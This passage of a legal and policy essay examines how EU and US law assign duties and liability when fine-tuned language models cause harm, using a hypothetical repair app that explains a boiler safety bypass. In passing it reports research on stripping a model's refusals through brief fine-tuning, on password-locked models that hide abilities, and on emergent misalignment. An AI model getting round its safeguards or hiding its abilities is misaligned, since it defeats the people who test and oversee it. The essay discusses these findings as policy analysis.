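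New York's RAISE Act covered the same companies using different criteria. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause accounted for the fact that distillation can transfer a lot of ability with little compute, which the EU's method of counting largely leaves out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027, on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

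An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with modifiers most directly. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm. The EU guidelines seem to divide responsibility in much the same way. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous.

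The table applies the three compute tests to invented modifications of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Modification | EU one-third test | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations, costing $30 million | Provider (42% of the original) | Not a frontier developer | Developer |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $120 million | Provider (167%) | Frontier developer | Developer |
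| 10^19 operations, to remove refusals | Below the line | Not a frontier developer | Original developer answers for the derivative |

Only SB 1047 gave an explicit answer on the last row, and it never became law.

### Duties upstream, downstream or both

Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that downstream developers can make a model more capable or disable its safety features, which can defeat rules aimed only at the original developer. But downstream developers are numerous, varied and growing in number, so regulating all of them directly would be hard to enforce and could hold back useful work. Governments could instead require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting which modifications people can make, or rely on softer tools such as voluntary guidance. Williams, Schuett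 and Anderljung expect that duties on original developers will be necessary, and think duties on downstream developers may also be justified if they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

The evidence on training supports the first of these conclusions fairly strongly. Only the original developer can decide what goes into pre-training, and leaving dangerous knowledge out has so far been harder to undo than training a model to hide it. The original developer can also test its model against attacks that need few resources before releasing it. A person who strips refusals to commit a crime won't file documentation with the AI Office, so in that case only a duty on the original developer is likely to have any effect before the harm.

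Duties on the original developer can't cover a modifier that spends more on training than the developer did. Moonshot had no practical way to test what Cursor's reinforcement learning would produce, because the training hadn't happened yet and depended on Cursor's tools and data. Such modifiers are few and well funded, and they can test their own models, so the usual objections to regulating downstream developers mostly don't apply to them. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify them, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of how much ability they added.

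A company with unusual data, such as years of unpublished laboratory results, could make a model considerably more dangerous in one field with a thousandth of the original compute. Neither the original developer's tests nor any of the compute thresholds would be likely to catch it. Lowering the threshold to reach that company would also cover thousands of harmless ones. A narrower rule, which would burden fewer of them, could require anyone who deliberately trains a highly capable model in a listed field, such as virology or offensive hacking, to test it for dangerous abilities before release, whatever the compute. Companies generally know what subject they are training on, so this would be easier to apply than a duty to check for consequences in general. It would still miss abilities that spread from training on harmless data, as happened with Maiwald and colleagues' protein models.

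## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm

The duties on providers apply before anything goes wrong. Once someone gets hurt, a court decides who pays under different rules. Whether fine-tuning elicited a dangerous ability or created it matters for causation (would the harm have happened without the work of the company being sued?), for defect (was the product unsafe when the company supplied it?) and for foreseeability (could the company reasonably have expected the harm?).

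### One injury and three companies

Suppose company A releases a base model for download. Company B fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of home-repair advice and sells the result to company C, which offers it to tenants as a repair app. A tenant asks how to stop a gas boiler from shutting itself off. The app explains how to bypass the safety cut-out, the tenant does so, and carbon monoxide poisons a neighbor.

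In one version of the case, A's base model can already explain how to bypass a boiler cut-out, but it gives working instructions in only 1 of 100 attempts and forum chatter in the other 99. B's fine-tuning examples never mention boiler cut-outs, yet after fine-tuning the model gives working instructions in 90 of 100 attempts. In the other version, A's training data contains nothing about boiler controls, and no prompt can get the instructions from the base model. B's examples include pages from a service manual that describe the bypass.

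To decide causation, courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the base model already had the ability, a tenant who asks once has a 90% chance of getting the instructions. Without B's fine-tuning, the chance would have been 1%. Without A's pre-training, it would have been close to zero, because B's examples contain nothing about the cut-out. Both companies' work was therefore necessary to reach 90%. Removing B's work lowers the chance by 89 percentage points, and removing A's lowers it by about 90. These reductions add up to about twice the total, so they can't be treated as each company's share of it.

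The number of attempts matters too. For a tenant who asks once, there is a 99% chance that B's fine-tuning made the difference. Someone willing to ask 100 times would have had a 63% chance of getting the instructions from the base model anyway, so the chance that B made the difference is 37%. American civil courts generally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, and the chance that B made the difference falls below 50% at about 69 attempts. Few tenants would ask that many times, but an attacker could easily do so with a program.

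If the base model lacked the ability, A's work was still necessary in a weak sense, because B's manual pages would have been useless without a model that could read them. A test of necessity therefore includes too many companies, so courts also ask whether the product was defective and whether the harm was foreseeable.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate an injured person even if it took every care. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release.

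The new rules cover products first supplied after 8 December 2026, so as of 5 December no language model falls under them. (Many law firms' summaries give 9 December, which was the cut-off until a correction in May.) Every open-weight model available today came out under the 1985 directive, which legislators wrote with physical goods in mind. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new rules. If B fine-tunes a 2025 model in 2027, the neighbor might have a claim against B under the new rules, but against A only under the 1985 directive.

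The Directive works through national laws, and most countries are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished and 13 countries, including France and Spain, as having made no significant progress. It leaves out Germany, which published its new act on 27 October, to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still published no draft on 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so people in the late countries may have to rely on older national law for a while.

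### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Article 4(18) applies the threshold for substantial modification in product-safety rules, if they set one. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk.

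B's fine-tuning probably qualifies in both scenarios. Raising the success rate of dangerous instructions from 1% to 90% increases the risk as surely as adding the instructions does, so B gains little by arguing that it only elicited an ability the model already had. B has a better argument if A predicted this kind of fine-tuning and its effects in its risk assessment, because the change was then foreseen. Oddly, a careful assessment by A could therefore protect B.

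The protection may make little difference in practice, because a company that develops a product or puts its own name on one is a manufacturer anyway. If B sells its model as its own, the neighbor doesn't need Article 8(2) to treat B as the manufacturer. Article 8(2) matters more when someone passes on a modified model under the original name.

Courts will also have to decide which threshold makes a modifier a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the Directive, and vice versa. This would be simple, but it would work badly with the Commission's one-third compute rule, since fine-tuning on B's 1,000 examples would never use that much compute. The Directive's fallback definition depends on how the modification affects the hazard, which is closer to what an injury claim is about.

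The word "control" is another difficulty. A manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it authorizes or consents to. If B had fine-tuned the model through a service on A's servers, A would very probably still be the manufacturer, and it couldn't defend itself by showing that the defect arose after release. A's position is less clear if it publishes the weights with a license that lets anyone modify them. If such a license counts as consent, A could be liable for every permitted fine-tune. A court might well decide that A must consent to a particular modification.

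Article 11(1)(g) gives modifiers a defense if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A bicycle shop that replaces the brakes isn't liable for a cracked frame, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the parameters a little, so B could hardly point to an untouched one. If B had added a few new parameters and left A's alone, as Morris and colleagues did with their 13, it could argue that the boiler knowledge was in the part it hadn't changed. But the defect is that the app readily gives tenants the instructions, and B's parameters did affect that. The defense should succeed if B's fine-tuning had nothing to do with the harm, for example because the app gave the same bad answer at the same rate before and after.

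### What A and C can expect

C sells the app under its own name, so it is also a manufacturer and is liable for defective components it built in. A may be liable as the maker of a defective component. If A released its model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the Directive doesn't apply to the model. Companies that build such software into a commercial product may still be liable, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) points out.

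| Company | The base model already had the ability | The base model lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A, which pre-trained the model | Exposed if a court finds the base model itself defective | Mostly safe |
| B, which fine-tuned it | Exposed, because it increased the risk | Exposed, because it added the hazard |
| C, which sells the app | Exposed as manufacturer of the app | Exposed as manufacturer of the app |

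If the ability was already present in the base model, A's best argument is that nobody is entitled to expect a raw base model to be safe for tenants, and that the fault lies in the design of the product built on it. That argument is fair for boilers, since heating engineers need to know how a cut-out works, but it would be much weaker for instructions on making a pathogen. A could not credibly argue that the state of knowledge made the problem impossible to discover, because asking the question 300 times would have had a 95% chance of revealing an ability that shows up once in 100 attempts.

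The neighbor can claim the whole sum from any company that is liable, and contracts between the companies can't limit that right. The company that pays can then seek repayment from the others under national law. So the argument over who created the ability mostly takes place in a second lawsuit, between A, B and C.

The rules on evidence also spare the neighbor much of that argument. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof an excessive difficulty, the court presumes a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland.

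Germany went further and let courts order disclosure from third parties. In a German suit against C alone, the court could ask A for its training records, although A could refuse to reveal trade secrets. A&O Shearman describes a new procedure in which an independent expert examines sensitive material such as training data, which the other side's lawyers can see but their clients can't. Such an expert could be the first outsider to check what a base model had learned.

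### Harms outside the Directive

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The neighbor's poisoning qualifies as personal injury. If the bypassed boiler had instead exploded and destroyed an office building, the company that owned the building could not claim. The law professor in Hacker and Holweg's example, whom a fine-tuned model falsely accuses of a crime, could not claim either unless the accusation made the professor ill.

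Those claims fall under national contract and tort law, where the injured party usually has to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). So if a fine-tuned model ruins someone's reputation, the victim may have to prove what B knew about its own training data, in a case that depends heavily on where the output came from.

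The Directive may also treat a developer's own later training differently from the AI Act, which counts a model as the same model throughout its life. DataGuidance explains that an update, or an AI system's continued learning, can be a substantial modification. A ten-year limit on claims then restarts from the modified version.

### Altered products in American courts

American product liability is mostly state law. Lanphear (2025), a lawyer at Reed Smith, writes that under the majority rule, electronic data isn't a "product" for strict liability. If a court applied that rule to a model, the neighbor would have to prove that a company was careless.

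Courts have long dealt with people who remove safety features from machines. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a third party's substantial alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable. On that reasoning, a model's original developer wouldn't be liable for harm caused by someone who fine-tunes away the model's refusals.

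The same court later allowed two ways around this. In Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986), it let a jury consider whether selling a forklift with a detachable overhead guard was a defect. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, it held that a manufacturer may have to warn about foreseeable alterations even when it isn't liable for the design. Many other states give foreseeability more weight from the start.

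Lopez seems the closest match for an open-weight model. Qi and colleagues removed most of a chat model's refusals in six update steps, a result any developer can now read. A claimant could argue that a safeguard this easy to remove is a detachable guard. The developer would answer that no known safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, so the alternative is to keep the weights private. A court may be reluctant to call every open release defective.

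In many states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must also show a reasonable alternative. Filtering pre-training data is now a serious candidate for that alternative, at least for narrow and dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did it with little extra computation and without noticeably lowering scores on general tests, though their models were small. The argument would not help the neighbor much, because a filter that removed boiler controls would also make the model worse at legitimate repairs.

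### Suppliers of components

A company that supplies a sound component generally isn't liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. In 1996, in a group of cases about jaw implants, a federal appeals court refused to hold DuPont liable for supplying the implant maker with Teflon, a material with many safe uses. A supplier can usually be liable, however, if the component itself is defective or if the supplier takes a substantial part in designing the finished product.

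If the base model lacked the boiler instructions, A is much like DuPont. If the base model had them, A is closer to a supplier whose material sometimes contains a contaminant, and the case depends on whether one answer in 100 makes the material defective. A also loses protection if its engineers helped B choose training data or tune the model.

A Florida ruling shows how the exception can apply to a model's supplier. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims about the app's design proceed as product claims. The judge also allowed claims against Google as a component maker, because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The judge decided only whether the complaint was sufficient, so the ruling didn't settle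 what Google's models contributed to the harm.

### The AI LEAD Act and other proposals

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue over them in federal court. It has not become law. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, still listed it with the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

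Its definitions nearly settle whether an elicited ability counts against the base model's developer. A system's "design" includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". So A couldn't excuse the boiler instructions by saying it never meant to teach them. The neighbor would still have to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing design was manifestly unreasonable.

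Under the bill, a deployer who makes a substantial modification to a system is liable as a developer. A modification is substantial only if it is deliberate, it changes the system's purpose, function or design, and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. B could argue that A anticipated the fine-tuning, since A released its weights so that others could adapt them. But the bill also defines a developer as anyone who "designs" a system and counts fine-tuning as part of design, so a court could still hold B liable as a developer.

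The original developer avoids strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. If the base model already showed the ability in one try out of 100, A contributed to the harm and the exception does not apply. If the ability came from B's manual pages, A has a good case for the exception. When both companies contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally means that each defendant owes the whole sum. If courts read it as dividing the damages, they would have to assign portions to two causes that were both necessary.

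The bill covers financial and reputational injury, so, unlike the Directive, it would help the falsely accused professor. It would also generally let a deployer that did not modify the model leave the case if the developer is in court and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer would take on its liability.

Other proposals would divide liability differently. Hawley announced another bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A pending New Jersey bill would hurt C the most. It would impose strict liability on any business that makes a chatbot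 available, even one that had no part in training it, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

### Re-running the base model

However the law divides the damages, someone will need evidence of what each company contributed. The most direct way to get it is Hacker and Holweg's test, which attributes the harm to the modifier if a saved copy of the base model doesn't produce the harmful output.

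If the base model lacked the ability, it will never produce the instructions, and the test will correctly show that B supplied them. But if the base model produces them once in 100 attempts, a test with ten attempts has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and A would escape liability although its model held the knowledge. Raising the number of attempts to 300 cuts that chance to about 5%. The testers should also put a few solved questions in the prompt, because a raw base model often fails to answer any question, harmful or not. Without those examples, they would blame the modifier for almost everything.

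Repeated sampling still misses abilities that appear only after light fine-tuning. Suppose the base model gives the instructions once in 100,000 attempts, but half the time after training on 100 harmless question-and-answer examples. In 300 attempts, testers would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing them. This worry is realistic, because O'Brien and colleagues used fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text to recover knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden.

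The testers can solve this by fine-tuning the base model as part of the test. They could take B's dataset, remove everything about gas appliances, train a fresh copy of A's model on the rest and sample it many times. If the instructions appear, the knowledge came from A. If they appear only after the testers restore the removed examples, B's data either supplied the knowledge or drew out what the model already had. To find out which, the testers could train on half the steps of the bypass and see whether the model fills in the others. A model that reliably does so probably learned them in pre-training, although it might occasionally work them out by reasoning. For a model of a few billion parameters, these runs would cost very little compared with a lawsuit.

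A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with their password-locked models, because the testers may have chosen the wrong examples. Even a positive result doesn't clear B, since raising a 1% rate to 90% is a real contribution to the harm.

Emergent misalignment is harder still. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving dangerous advice on other subjects, though the code contains no such advice. Re-running the base model may show that it behaves acceptably, which would put the blame on the modifier, whose data did trigger the change. But hardly any modifier could have foreseen this in 2024, so it is better to ask what a careful company would have tested for at the time.

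Because of these problems, the comparison works better as a starting point than as a final test. If the base model behaves well over many attempts, a court could presume that the modifier is responsible and let the modifier rebut this with test fine-tuning. For that to be fair, someone other than A has to run the tests. When B fine-tunes through A's service, only A holds the base model, and A has an interest in the result.

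### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The law could avoid arguing about where a capability came from by placing the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the least cost. Hacker and Holweg use this principle to defend duties on the original developer, because one company can address a problem at its source instead of a thousand downstream companies each addressing it separately.

The argument is strong when the same hazard reaches every modifier. Suppose a filter costs A $200,000 once, and testing for the hazard costs each modifier $2,000. With 1,000 modifiers, the filter costs a tenth as much as the testing. With only 20 modifiers in the repair business, testing costs $40,000 and is cheaper, even before counting what legitimate users lose to the filter. So the principle favors holding A liable for knowledge that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and B liable for advice that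 is dangerous mainly in a tenants' app. If B's manual pages supplied the instructions, B could have prevented the harm by deleting them. C may be able to prevent it most cheaply, by refusing questions about gas appliances.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides duties by four criteria: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. On control, Teichmann argues that holding the original developer to some obligations becomes impractical once the weights are public, so the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. This is reasonable for duties like monitoring use, but less so for compensation, because the developer chose to give up control and could foresee what would follow. Lowering a company's liability whenever it gives up control would also reward companies for doing so.

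Which precaution is cheapest can also depend on what precautions the other companies take. Filtering by A and testing by B may both be worth their cost, and a rule that always makes A pay would leave B with little reason to test. If A and B are jointly liable and can then claim against each other, both have a reason to take care, provided that courts can tell roughly what each contributed. Joint liability also protects the neighbor if B is a small firm with no money, because A or C then bears the loss. A can prepare for that by requiring its business customers to carry insurance, but it has no such control over strangers who download its weights.
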